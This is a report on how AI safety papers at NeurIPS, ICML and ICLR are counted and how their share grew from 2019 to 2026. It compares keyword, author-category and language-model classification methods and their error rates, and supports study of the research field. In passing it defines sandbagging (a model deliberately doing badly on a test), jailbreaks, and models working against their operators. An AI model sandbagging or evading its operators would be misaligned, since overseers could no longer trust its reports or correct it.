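# Safety research at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR: what paper counts show about its growth and causes

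## The three conferences, how their papers are counted, and what is in dispute

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence, especially from capable systems that act against their developers' intentions, that people misuse, or that nobody can reliably control. Some researchers define it much more broadly. Much of its peer-reviewed work appears at the three largest conferences in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. These are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The number of safety papers at these conferences grew from very few in 2019 to hundreds a year by the mid-2020s. Several projects have counted these papers, partly to measure the field's size and partly to learn why it grew.

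All three conferences meet once a year and take papers on nearly anything in machine learning, from optimisation theory to robotics. ICML held its 43rd meeting in Seoul in July 2026, with 20,456 people there in person on the opening day, compared with 6,483 in 2019 (ICML, 2026). ICLR, the youngest of the three, first met in 2013.

In most sciences a career rests on journal articles, but computer science relies more on conferences. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) calls peer-reviewed conferences the field's primary publication venue, on a par with journals or preferred to them. David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman defended this practice to university promotion committees in 1999, in the Computing Research Association's *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*. They wrote that conference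 papers reached print in about seven months, compared with one to two years for journal articles, received four or five reviews instead of two or three, and let authors present their work to peers.

NeurIPS still keeps roughly that pace. Its *Call For Papers 2026* set the full-paper deadline at 6 May and decisions at 24 September, and the meeting opens in Sydney on 6 December (NeurIPS, 2026). A count for a given year therefore lags the research by at least some months, which matters to anyone matching a rise in papers to an event.

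### From submission to acceptance

The NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026) describes a review procedure that the other two conferences largely share. Authors upload an anonymous paper of at most nine pages, plus references and appendices. Reviewers, many of whom have submitted papers themselves, each write an assessment and give a score without knowing who wrote the paper, and they remain anonymous to the authors. The authors then reply in writing and discuss the paper with the reviewers and an area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of submissions. The reviewers and area chair hold a final discussion without the authors, after which the area chair writes a summary judgement. Senior area chairs and the program chairs, who run the whole process, give most scrutiny to cases where the reviewers and area chair disagree.

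NeurIPS's main track received 21,575 papers in 2025 and accepted 5,290, or 24.52%, a rate similar to earlier years, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The same report says that venue space played a negligible part in acceptance decisions. NeurIPS therefore has no fixed number of places for which topics compete, and acceptances grow with submissions.

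*A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (2026) reports 19,525 submissions, of which the conference accepted 5,355. The organisers rejected 779 for breaking the rules, in some cases because the reference lists contained papers that do not exist. Authors withdrew about 5,000 more, usually a sign of unfavourable reviews. Halfway through the discussion, somebody scraped and released the names of authors and reviewers, and the organisers reset every score and reassigned the area chairs. They later found that acceptances tracked reviewers' opinions about as closely as in previous years, so there is no obvious reason to treat ICLR 2026 as an outlier when counting papers.

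An acceptance means that about four specialists and an area chair thought the work good enough for the programme. It doesn't guarantee that the result is correct, and other reviewers might have decided differently. In 2021, NeurIPS tested how often decisions would differ by sending a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and that rerunning the review would change about half the list of accepted papers.

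The breakdown in Huang (2026), *The Review Lottery*, shows how those two numbers are consistent. Of 882 papers, one committee accepted 206 and the other 195, but only 99 were accepted by both. The committees agreed on most papers because they both rejected most papers. If they had chosen at random, they would have shared about 46 acceptances, so the reviews do carry information. Huang also built a statistical model of ICLR's public review scores from 2017 to 2025 and estimated disagreement at 20–25%, with no robust trend. The model somewhat understates disagreement compared with the 2021 experiment, but it gives no sign that acceptance has come to mean less as the conferences grew.

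Chance in reviewing mostly averages out in a count of papers on a topic, unless the count is small. It might shift a count of 1,000 by about thirty, or 3%, but a count of 30 by five or six, or nearly 20%. A change in reviewers' taste would not average out. If reviewers came to favor safety papers, more would be accepted even if nobody wrote more of them.

### Counts and shares

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications. It works with a few kinds of data:

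- **Counts** of papers, by year, venue or topic.
- **Affiliations**, the institutions that authors list. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, for instance, recorded whether each of 56,800 papers had an author from industry.
- **Co-authorship**, from which one can draw a network of who works with whom, as Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, did for researchers in safety and in ethics.
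- **Citations**, the usual stand-in for influence.

Conference size affects all of these. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared seven AI conferences by h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. NeurIPS came first with 564, but it had also published by far the most papers. When the h-index was divided by the number of papers, NeurIPS fell to fifth, and NAACL, a small conference on language processing with the lowest h-index of the seven, rose to first. This division probably overcorrects, since an h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers, but size clearly explains much of the first ranking.

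A count of safety papers can also rise simply because the conferences have grown. The three together accepted 2,701 papers in 2019 and 12,249 in 2025, so a topic that kept the same share would have four and a half times as many papers. A topic that grew from 50 papers to 200 would have fallen from 1.9% of the total to 1.6%.

Silva and Oduro (2026) collected the papers accepted at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025 for *Whose Safety?*, a study of how research on AI safety and AI ethics treats racism against Black people. The table gives their figures for the three conferences, along with the conferences' own figures for 2026.

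| Year | NeurIPS | ICML | ICLR | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,898 | 1,084 | 687 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 2,334 | 1,183 | 859 | 4,376 |
| 2022 | 2,671 | 1,233 | 1,094 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 3,218 | 1,828 | 1,573 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4,034 | 2,610 | 2,260 | 8,904 |
| 2025 | 5,286 | 3,330 | 3,703 | 12,319 |
| 2026 | not yet counted | 6,552 | 5,355 | 11,907 (two conferences) |

Their total for 2025 is 70 papers above the 12,249 given earlier. Such counts rarely match exactly, and a difference of half a percent doesn't matter here. The last row, for 2026, covers only ICML and ICLR, which together accepted nearly as many papers as all three conferences did in 2025. A raw count for 2026 is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out NeurIPS, and inflated, because the other two conferences grew.

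The remedy is the **accepted share**: safety papers divided by all papers accepted at the same venues in the same year. Write *S* for the number of safety papers, *N* for all accepted papers and *s* = *S*/*N* for the share. Growth in the count then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{S_{\text{later}}}{S_{\text{earlier}}}=\frac{s_{\text{later}}}{s_{\text{earlier}}}\times\frac{N_{\text{later}}}{N_{\text{earlier}}}$$

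Silva and Oduro found that the number of safety papers at the ten conferences they studied rose 38-fold from 2020 to 2025. The conferences grew 2.9-fold over the same period, so the share of papers on safety rose 13-fold, which is still a very large increase but a third of the rise in the raw count.

Safety's share of papers can rise because more people work on safety or because other topics shrink. The pooled share can also rise because the mix of conferences changes. ICLR supplied 19% of the three conferences' papers in 2020 and 30% in 2025, so if a larger fraction of its papers were about safety than at the other two, the pooled share would have risen even if the share at each conference had stayed the same. Both the count and the share depend on how safety papers are identified, whether by searching for a list of words or by having a language model read every abstract.

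### Work outside the proceedings

These counts cover the **main track**, the conference's own peer-reviewed papers, and leave out workshops. A workshop is a one-day meeting on a single subject. Many have papers of their own, and new topics often get their first dedicated session at one. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 477 workshop proposals for its 2026 meeting, ICML held 44 workshops, and ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 40. NeurIPS lets authors submit the same work to the main track and to a workshop that publishes no formal proceedings, so including workshop papers would count some work twice.

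NeurIPS also reviews datasets and position papers in separate tracks. Silva and Oduro's 2025 total for NeurIPS is within four papers of the chairs' figure for the main track alone, so a new test for dangerous behaviour in chatbots that went to the datasets track would be missing from their count. Journal papers are also missing, even those presented at the conference. NeurIPS included 88 of these in its 2026 programme (NeurIPS, 2026).

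The counts also leave out work that is never submitted to a conference. Some researchers post preprints, manuscripts that have not been through review, and never submit them anywhere. AI companies publish long reports on the safety testing of their own models. A good deal of argument about safety takes place on web forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. These omissions probably affect counts of safety research more than counts of most other machine learning research, because safety research, as Silva and Oduro describe it, grew up mainly outside universities, with its own vocabulary and overlapping sources of funding.

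The proceedings show some sign of this. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro identified, only 28 dealt with deceptive models, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological weapons or methods for containing a model that may be working against its operators. Much of this work probably comes out in other forms, though there may just be little of it. Either way, the proceedings are a better guide to how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning than to how much safety research there is.

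### The surge, the field-builders and the two questions

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. With further training, it can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made LLMs famous. The **LLM surge** is the rapid rise in LLM research across machine learning from about 2023. The NeurIPS chairs say LLMs became a popular topic so quickly that even experienced reviewers may struggle to judge it.

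A paper that won an award at ICLR in 2026 is typical. Philippe Laban and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 conversations with LLMs and found that the models did 39% worse, on average, in conversations of several turns than in conversations of one. Nobody could have written that paper in 2019, because the models did not exist. But the surge does not explain all of the conferences' growth. Coakley and colleagues count 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, and this report's three conferences had nearly doubled their 2019 total by 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any effect.

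**Field-building** is deliberate effort to enlarge a research area through grants, fellowships, training, workshops, prizes and agenda papers (papers that lay out problems for others to take up). Examples in AI safety include MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for a period of full-time research, and grants from the foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) to university groups and independent researchers. Field-building can also fund critics of the field, such as Silva and Oduro, who are sharply critical of AI safety and did most of their study during a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics.

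The counts raise two questions. The first is when safety became a recognised area of machine learning. The answer depends on the test for recognition, which could be a certain share of the papers or a place among the subject categories on the submission form. The second is how far field-building caused the growth, which has two rival explanations. The LLM surge may have drawn people to safety problems without any help from field-building programmes such as safety fellowships. Part of the growth may also be **relabelling**, where authors apply the term "safety" to a kind of work that earlier went under another name.

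All three explanations can apply to a single paper. For example, a doctoral student on a safety grant might write a paper on jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards. The grant is field-building, and the chatbot is a product of the surge. Ten years earlier, the student might have attacked image classifiers instead and called the subject adversarial robustness. Crediting the paper to the grant would require knowing what the student would have done without it, which can't be learned from paper counts.

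## What counts as a safety paper

Estimates of the share of ICLR 2026 that was about safety range from 4% to nearly 18%. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) sorts the conference's 5,410 posters into overlapping topics and puts 953 of them, or 17.6%, under safety, alignment and jailbreaks. It lists only 225 LLM papers that deal directly with safety, jailbreaks or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), which is 4.2% of the posters. Authors had to choose one category for each submission, and they put 7.7% in the category that includes safety. The estimates differ because different people or programs classified the papers, and they defined "safety" differently.

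Counts of safety papers usually use one of three methods. A **keyword count** includes every paper whose title or abstract contains a term from a fixed list. A count by **primary area** uses the subject category that authors choose when they submit. In a **model-classified count**, a language model reads each title and abstract and assigns the paper to a class.

### Keywords

Keyword searches are cheap and anyone can repeat them, but they bring in a lot of unrelated work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, started their review of the safety literature with a search of two large databases, Web of Science and Scopus. A paper had to meet three conditions:

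1. Its title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI, such as "machine learning".
2. They also contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align".
3. They also contained a word connected with designing, deploying, operating or decommissioning a system, such as "model", "data", "online" or "delete".

The search returned 2,666 papers, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh added 117 more by following citations from 11 influential ones. They read the titles and abstracts, then the full texts, and kept 383 papers, about one in seven. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no safety motive, or applied only to one narrow domain.

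"Robust" probably accounts for much of the excess, since researchers use it for almost any method that tolerates noisy data. "Alignment" has a similar problem because, as Silva and Oduro point out, it can mean lining up two images as well as fitting a system to human values.

A longer, more specific list of terms can catch most safety papers, but it can also flag many papers on other subjects. For *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller drew 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms from surveys of the two fields. The safety terms range from "corrigibility" (how readily a system accepts correction or shutdown) and "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test) to "out-of-distribution", "testing" and "validation". They tested the lists on 225 papers they had labelled by hand: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 on neither. The safety list caught 90.67% of the safety papers, but it also flagged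 41.3% of the papers that were not about safety.

Neither figure applies well to a whole conference. The 90.67% is inflated because the test papers came from the same surveys as the keywords. The 41.3% must be far too high for ordinary papers, because only 1,970 of the 15,407 NeurIPS papers in the study, or 13%, matched any term on either list. Many of the false alarms in the test were probably ethics papers, which use many of the same words as safety papers.

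### The authors' own choice

Authors pick a primary area from the conference's list when they submit a paper. According to *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021), conferences may assign an area chair to each research area, so authors have some reason to choose carefully. One can count papers by area by downloading the submission records and tallying these choices. In *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a forum user called root gives a tally for 19,658 submissions. Alignment, fairness and safety together had 1,512 (7.69%), and explainable AI had 689 (3.50%).

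This method needs no classifier, and the people choosing the category know the work. However, the lists have no category for safety alone. The NeurIPS 2024 call for papers gives safety as one of six examples under "Social and economic aspects of machine learning", alongside fairness, interpretability and privacy. ICLR puts it under societal considerations, with fairness and privacy. The ICLR 2025 categories listed in *InnoEval* (2026) add "alignment" to that heading and give interpretability its own category. *ReproBridge* (2026), which adapts ICML's 2026 topics, groups safety with interpretability, verification, privacy and causality as "trustworthy" machine learning. A paper on interpreting a small neural network would therefore share a category with safety papers at NeurIPS but not at ICLR.

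Authors also can pick only one category. A paper on jailbreaks fits "foundation or frontier models, including LLMs", the largest category at ICLR 2026, about as well as it fits safety. This may partly explain why safety's category has hardly grown as a share of submissions. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) reports 535 papers in it at ICLR 2024, or 7.3% of the roughly 7,300 submissions, compared with 7.7% two years later. The share of papers that models classified as safety rose steeply over much the same period. Alternatively, safety may have grown within its category while fairness and privacy shrank. The tallies are consistent with either explanation.

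Finally, these are shares of submissions, and acceptance rates vary by topic. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* grouped the ICLR 2020 submissions by their text and found acceptance rates ranging from 11% for a group on learning from few examples to 53% for one on adversarial attacks.

### A language model as the reader

Roytburg and Miller used a language model to filter out false matches from their keyword search. Of 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, 11,831 matched their keywords. They gave these to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, eight at a time, and asked whether each paper's main contribution was to AI safety or AI ethics. For each paper, the model returned a yes or no, a category, a confidence level and a one-sentence reason. The filter left 6,442 papers.

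Roytburg and Miller's final labels, though, come from the keywords again. They divide the number of safety terms a paper matches by the total number of safety and ethics terms it matches. A paper that scores 1 is labelled pure safety, one that scores 0 is pure ethics, and the rest are mixed. An abstract with "jailbreaking", "honesty" and "misinformation" would score two thirds. This method gave 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones.

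The share of papers that passed each step of the pipeline differed sharply between NeurIPS and ICLR. At NeurIPS, 13% of papers matched a keyword, and the model accepted about half of those. At ICLR, only 6% matched, and the model accepted 602 of the 613. The two conferences publish similar work, so the difference more likely comes from the data or the matching than from the papers. These counts are therefore a poor basis for comparing ICLR with NeurIPS.

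Silva and Oduro skipped the keywords and had a model read all 69,290 papers in their study, in two stages:

1. **Screening.** DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an inexpensive model that anyone can download, put each paper in one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. The prompt told it to choose ethics or safety when unsure, because the second stage could remove a paper wrongly kept but could not recover one wrongly dropped. It put 3,172 papers under safety and 5,202 under ethics.
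2. **Confirmation.** A later version of the model reread those papers with a prompt of about 4,100 words, which included worked examples of borderline cases. It scored how central the concern was: 1 for a side note, 2 for a goal equal to others and 3 for the main goal. Papers that scored 1 left the study. Of the 3,172 safety papers, 2,182 stayed.

The second stage also assigned each paper to a subfield. The model recorded any disagreement with the screen's classification but could not change a paper's class. Using the long prompt only on screened papers cut the cost by about 81%.

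The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes statistics on AI research, trained its own classifier. Staff labelled articles by hand over several rounds, refining the definition as they went. ETO then wrote simple rules, mostly based on keywords, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time. It used these rules together to give a large set of articles rough labels, and trained the classifier on those labels. The classifier therefore reflects the staff's judgement only indirectly, and ETO asks readers to treat its figures as estimates.

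### Narrow and broad definitions

The **narrow definition** of safety covers work on the misalignment, misuse or loss of control of highly capable systems, and work on understanding those systems. The **broad definition** adds work on the robustness, uncertainty, verification and explainability of any model, however simple.

Silva and Oduro use the narrow definition, although they don't endorse it. They chose it because it resembles the one AI companies apply in their own safety policies, and because it keeps ordinary reliability improvements from being counted as safety work.

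Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want a broad definition. They object mainly to tying safety to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. They think this excludes researchers who work on safety for other reasons, misleads the public about the field, and leads people who doubt the extreme scenarios to resist safety measures in general. They also see safe AI as a continuation of older safety engineering, in aviation for example, which didn't need the threat of a catastrophe for all humanity to justify it.

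Both the broad and narrow definitions of a safety paper have merit, but for measuring growth the choice is mostly practical. A broad count includes a large body of work that was already well established in 2019, while a narrow count starts near zero.

Broad definitions also differ. ETO counts any research focused on making AI systems work as intended "with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This includes work on unwanted bias, which Roytburg and Miller classify as ethics. It excludes most work on privacy, as well as research agendas, such as a paper that sets out problems for the whole field to work on.

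The table applies the definitions to six kinds of paper. The narrow column follows Silva and Oduro's rules, and the broad column follows the practice of Roytburg and Miller, ETO, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh.

| Paper | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness of an image classifier | No | Yes |
| Jailbreak attack on a chatbot | Yes | Yes |
| Preference training that also makes a model more useful | If safety is at least an equal goal | Usually |
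| Interpretability of a toy network | Yes, if the insight is general | Yes |
| Machine unlearning | Depends on the purpose | Depends on the counter |
| Safe reinforcement learning | Usually not | Yes |

Silva and Oduro's rules put adversarial robustness under reliability for narrow vision models and under safety for LLMs and agents, because misuse of a highly capable system can do more damage. But the research can be very similar. Whether the model is an image classifier or a chatbot, researchers might craft an input that makes it misbehave and then propose a defence.

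Preference training is harder to classify. People or another model compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. Companies use it to make chatbots refuse dangerous requests and follow instructions, and many papers work on both. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh count instruction-following from human feedback as safety work, since it gives people more control over the model. ETO includes alignment with human intentions but is less likely to include papers that stress gains on benchmarks. Silva and Oduro decide based on how the abstract presents the work. The choice can greatly affect a count, since PIRA Blog lists 503 LLM papers on alignment and preference training at ICLR 2026, more than twice its 225 papers directly on safety.

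Silva and Oduro count interpretability research on toy networks as safety research if it yields general insight into how models represent things or reason. A toy network, with perhaps a few hundred artificial neurons, is not a highly capable system, but the rationale is that methods that work on small networks may later work on large ones. Interpretability accounts for 761 of their 2,182 safety papers, so a stricter rule might noticeably reduce the total.

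Machine unlearning means removing the influence of some training data from a model after training. Papers that aim to honour people's requests to delete their records count as privacy research, which Silva and Oduro class as ethics. Research on removing knowledge of how to make a weapon counts as safety even under the narrow definition. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list efficient unlearning among their safety methods without distinguishing between these aims.

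In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits, such as a speed that a robot must not exceed while it learns. It is one of the main clusters in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review. Silva and Oduro classify much of it as general machine learning because, in their view, "safe" has a different meaning there.

### The same papers under two definitions

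Silva and Oduro checked their labels against those of *Mind the Gap!*, matching 4,317 of a possible 5,446 papers by title, conference and year. The rows below are *Mind the Gap!*'s categories, and the percentages show how Silva and Oduro's screen classified the same papers.

| *Mind the Gap!* category | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
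| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two studies largely agree on which papers are about ethics. But of the 1,882 papers that *Mind the Gap!* classified as safety, the screen put only 27.3% (about 514) in its own safety class. The confirmation stage would have removed some of those 514.

Silva and Oduro attribute the gap to definitions, since *Mind the Gap!* counts robustness, uncertainty and verification as safety. That explains the 31.0% of papers placed in the reliability class. Counting those papers as safety raises agreement to 58.3%, but the classifications still differ on about four papers in ten. Most of these were classified as general machine learning, so the disagreement is over whether they concern safety at all. Some will be safe reinforcement learning. Others may be mistakes by one model or the other,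 and nobody has checked how many.

The comparison starts from the papers in *Mind the Gap!*, so it can't show what that study missed. Of the 3,172 papers that Silva and Oduro's screen classified as safety, about 680 are among the matched papers. Some of the others are absent because *Mind the Gap!* has no papers from NeurIPS or ICML in 2025, and some because their titles failed to match. The rest must have matched no keyword or been rejected by Gemini. A broad definition doesn't guarantee a larger count if the search misses relevant papers.

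Agreement was also worst at NeurIPS, one of the large conferences whose safety papers this report counts. There, 37.3% of the matched papers fell in Silva and Oduro's ethics or safety class, compared with 96.6% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability.

### How reliable the labels are

To test their classifier, Silva and Oduro had a second model, Google's Gemma 4 26B, label samples of the same papers with the same prompts. The models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as either ethics or safety. Two careless readers would also agree on most papers, because most concern neither subject, so the 98% is less impressive than it sounds.

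Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. DeepSeek kept 12.1% of the papers, and Gemma would have kept 12.5%. If both had chosen at random at those rates, they would have agreed on about 78% of papers, mostly by both dropping them. They actually agreed on about 98%, so kappa is about (0.98 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78), or 0.9. Silva and Oduro's figure, calculated without rounding the inputs, is 0.89.

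Results were worse at the confirmation stage, where the models judged whether the concern was central enough. They agreed on 85% of papers, but kappa was only 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.61). Kappa falls sharply when one answer dominates, and 77% of screened papers pass this stage. Gwet's AC1, a related measure less affected by this imbalance, was 0.79.

Even so, the disagreement matters for the count. A kappa of 0.46 with 85% agreement implies a chance agreement of about 72%, and therefore that Gemma passed roughly nine papers in ten. If Gemma had confirmed the papers, the final number of safety papers would probably have been well above 2,182.

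One of the two authors then judged the 131 cases, covering 124 papers, where the models differed on any label that the study relies on. The author agreed with DeepSeek in 96 of them (73%), including 29 of the 34 on centrality, which is some reason to prefer DeepSeek's stricter reading there. On the initial screen, the author agreed with DeepSeek in only 12 of 30 cases. All 18 errors were papers that DeepSeek had kept and the author would have dropped. Errors in that direction are expected, because the prompt included an instruction to keep doubtful papers.

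One person did the review, working from titles and abstracts with a guide based on the prompts, so it tests whether the model followed the definition, not whether another expert would agree. The review covered only papers on which the two models disagreed, so nobody looked at any safety papers that both had dropped. The sample for the screen had 200 papers from the two classes that the study dropped, and these represented about 61,000 papers. If one in 200 of the dropped papers were about safety, the study would have missed about 300, but a random sample of 200 would contain none of them more than a third of the time.

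*Mind the Gap!* reports a similar check, in which two people judged 120 of Gemini's decisions. They agreed with each other on 111, and the paper gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. But 111/120 is 0.925, so the figure appears to be the raw agreement, and the true kappa is probably lower. Each person agreed with Gemini on more than 90% of the decisions. All 120 papers had already matched a keyword, so this check can't show what the keywords missed either.

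### Why rare classes distort growth

Even a very accurate classifier can badly misestimate the growth of a rare topic. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of safety papers (its sensitivity) and rejects 99.5% of all others (its specificity). Suppose also that the true share of safety papers rises from 0.3% to 8%, and the conferences accept 10,000 papers at both the start and the end of the period.

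| | Early year | Late year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 30 | 800 |
| Safety papers found | 27 | 720 |
| Other papers wrongly called safety | 50 | 46 |
| Measured count | 77 | 766 |
| Measured share | 0.77% | 7.7% |

The true share rose 27-fold, but the measured share rose only tenfold. The measured share is nearly right in the late year because missed papers and false alarms almost cancel out. It is much too high in the early year because false alarms outnumber real safety papers by almost two to one.

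If one knows the error rates, the measured share *m* can be turned back into the true share *s*:

$$s=\frac{m-(1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

For the early year this gives (0.0077 − 0.005)/0.895, or 0.3%, as it should. But the answer is extremely sensitive to specificity. If the classifier correctly rejects 99.3% of other papers instead of 99.5%, the true share for the same measurement is 0.08%. Telling those two rates apart would require checking thousands of unrelated papers by hand, and none of these projects has done so.

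Something like this seems to happen in Silva and Oduro's data. They report that the share of papers confirmed as safety ran about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the screened share every year, and they take the steady gap as evidence that the generous screen did not create the trend. This is a fair argument about the rise in percentage points, which is about six with or without the confirmation stage, but it does not hold for the multiple. Their 13-fold rise is from 0.5% to 6.4%, and adding 1.5 points to each gives 2.0% and 7.9%, a fourfold rise. The multiple therefore depends heavily on the confirmation stage, where the two models agreed least.

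The example assumes that error rates stay the same over the years, but they may change. A model may recognise a jailbreak paper from 2025 more easily than a safety paper from 2019, which used less settled vocabulary. Missing more of the early papers would exaggerate growth, although false alarms in those years would offset some of the exaggeration.

### Judging old papers by a new definition

Silva and Oduro adapted their list of safety subfields from two research agendas published in 2025, one by Anthropic and the other, the Singapore Consensus, by an international group of researchers. They say in a footnote that standards are changing quickly and that their definition reflects the dominant one at the time of writing. They apply this definition to papers going back to 2020.

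Researchers at that time defined the field differently. *Mind the Gap!* traces the technical agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Its five problems included safe exploration, which means learning by trial and error without doing damage, and robustness to distributional shift, which means coping with data unlike the training data. Under the narrow definition, most work on these two problems now counts as reliability or general machine learning. The count may therefore leave out people who worked in 2019 on a safety problem then considered central. As a result, it understates how much safety research was done in the early years and overstates the growth since.

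The rule about adversarial attacks adds to the effect. If researchers published 100 papers on such attacks in 2019, all on image classifiers, and another 100 in 2025, 60 of them on LLMs, the narrow count for this topic would rise from 0 to 60 even though the amount of research had not changed. The rule would cause this rise regardless of how researchers described their work. Because the narrow count rises simply as LLMs become more common, it can't be neutral evidence on whether the LLM surge made safety research grow.

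Classifying papers in hindsight can also make growth look slower. Interpretability and related work made up 56% of the 34 safety papers that Silva and Oduro found for 2020, or about 19 papers. Some of these researchers may have wanted only to understand neural networks, and would have been surprised to see their work counted as AI safety. Including their papers raises the starting point. Because there were so few papers in the early years, a handful of such decisions changes the growth multiple considerably.

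Keyword lists have the same weakness. Roytburg and Miller took theirs largely from recent surveys, and terms such as "prompt injection" and "model organism" (a model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it) were rarely used in this sense in 2020. Primary areas have less of this problem because authors chose them when they submitted their papers, but the conferences have changed the headings.

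The obvious test is to classify the same papers twice, using one safety agenda from before 2020 and one from 2025, and see whether safety's share rises under both. Silva and Oduro's data allow part of this test, because they class reliability separately and it can be added to safety for a broader count. But that count would still miss much of the safe reinforcement learning of 2020, which their classifier puts in general machine learning with tens of thousands of other papers.

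## How many safety papers there are, 2019 to 2026

In 2019, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together accepted 9 papers on AI safety. In 2025 they accepted 744, and in 2026 ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of all accepted papers in 2019 to 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026.

These figures cover all 55,794 papers that the three conferences have accepted since 2019, except those at NeurIPS 2026. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash classified each paper from its title and abstract, and it labeled 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as safety under the narrow definition. The table compares this count with that of Silva and Oduro, which covers ten conferences from 2020 to 2025: the same three, the general AI conference AAAI, three on language processing and three on ethics.

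| Year | Accepted, three conferences | Safety papers | Share | Safety papers, ten conferences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | not covered | |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 126 for both years | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | (as above) | (as above) |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
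| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | not covered | |

The 126 papers for 2021 and 2022 are what remains of Silva and Oduro's total of 2,182 after subtracting the other years.

Both series stayed at or below about 1% until 2022, reached 1.5% in 2023 and more than doubled in 2024. Since then, the share at the three conferences has risen by about two percentage points a year (1.9 in 2025 and 2.3 in 2026), which is closer to linear than exponential growth.

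ICLR makes up a growing part of the total, but this has little effect on the pooled share of safety papers because the share is similar at all three conferences. Acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30% throughout, so the conferences' growth came from more submissions.

The two projects' totals of accepted papers differ most in 2021, when the three-conference count has 298 more papers than Silva and Oduro found at the same venues. Using Silva and Oduro's total would raise the share of safety papers that year only from 0.66% to 0.71%.

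### How independent the two counts are

The close match between the series is only limited evidence that they are accurate, because the two projects used almost the same method. Both gave titles and abstracts to DeepSeek models, V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash, which probably make many of the same mistakes. Most of the papers are also the same, since 59% of Silva and Oduro's come from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

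The classification schemes are also nearly identical. Both have four classes, including a safety class labelled "frontier & misalignment" and a class that combines truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI. The three-conference count divides safety into 17 subfields. Silva and Oduro use the same 17 and add "harm and trustworthiness evaluations" and "auditing and third-party evaluation". The shared subfields include some that few people would think to list separately, such as "strategy and forecasting", which has six papers in Silva and Oduro's data.

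The two groups probably didn't arrive at these lists independently. Silva and Oduro credit their subfields to two research agendas from 2025 and don't cite the three-conference count. That count was probably done first, because it used the older DeepSeek model, but this doesn't show that anyone borrowed from it. Both projects could have started from a third list. In any case, the agreement is good evidence that the result can be reproduced with this definition and this kind of model, but not that a different definition would give the same growth.

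The two counts also agree more on the number of safety papers than on their subjects. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability and related work made up 56% of safety papers in 2020, while robustness, defences, alignment training and testing for threats together made up 18%. The periods and conferences don't match exactly, but with so few papers, the two projects probably counted rather different ones and reached similar totals partly by luck.

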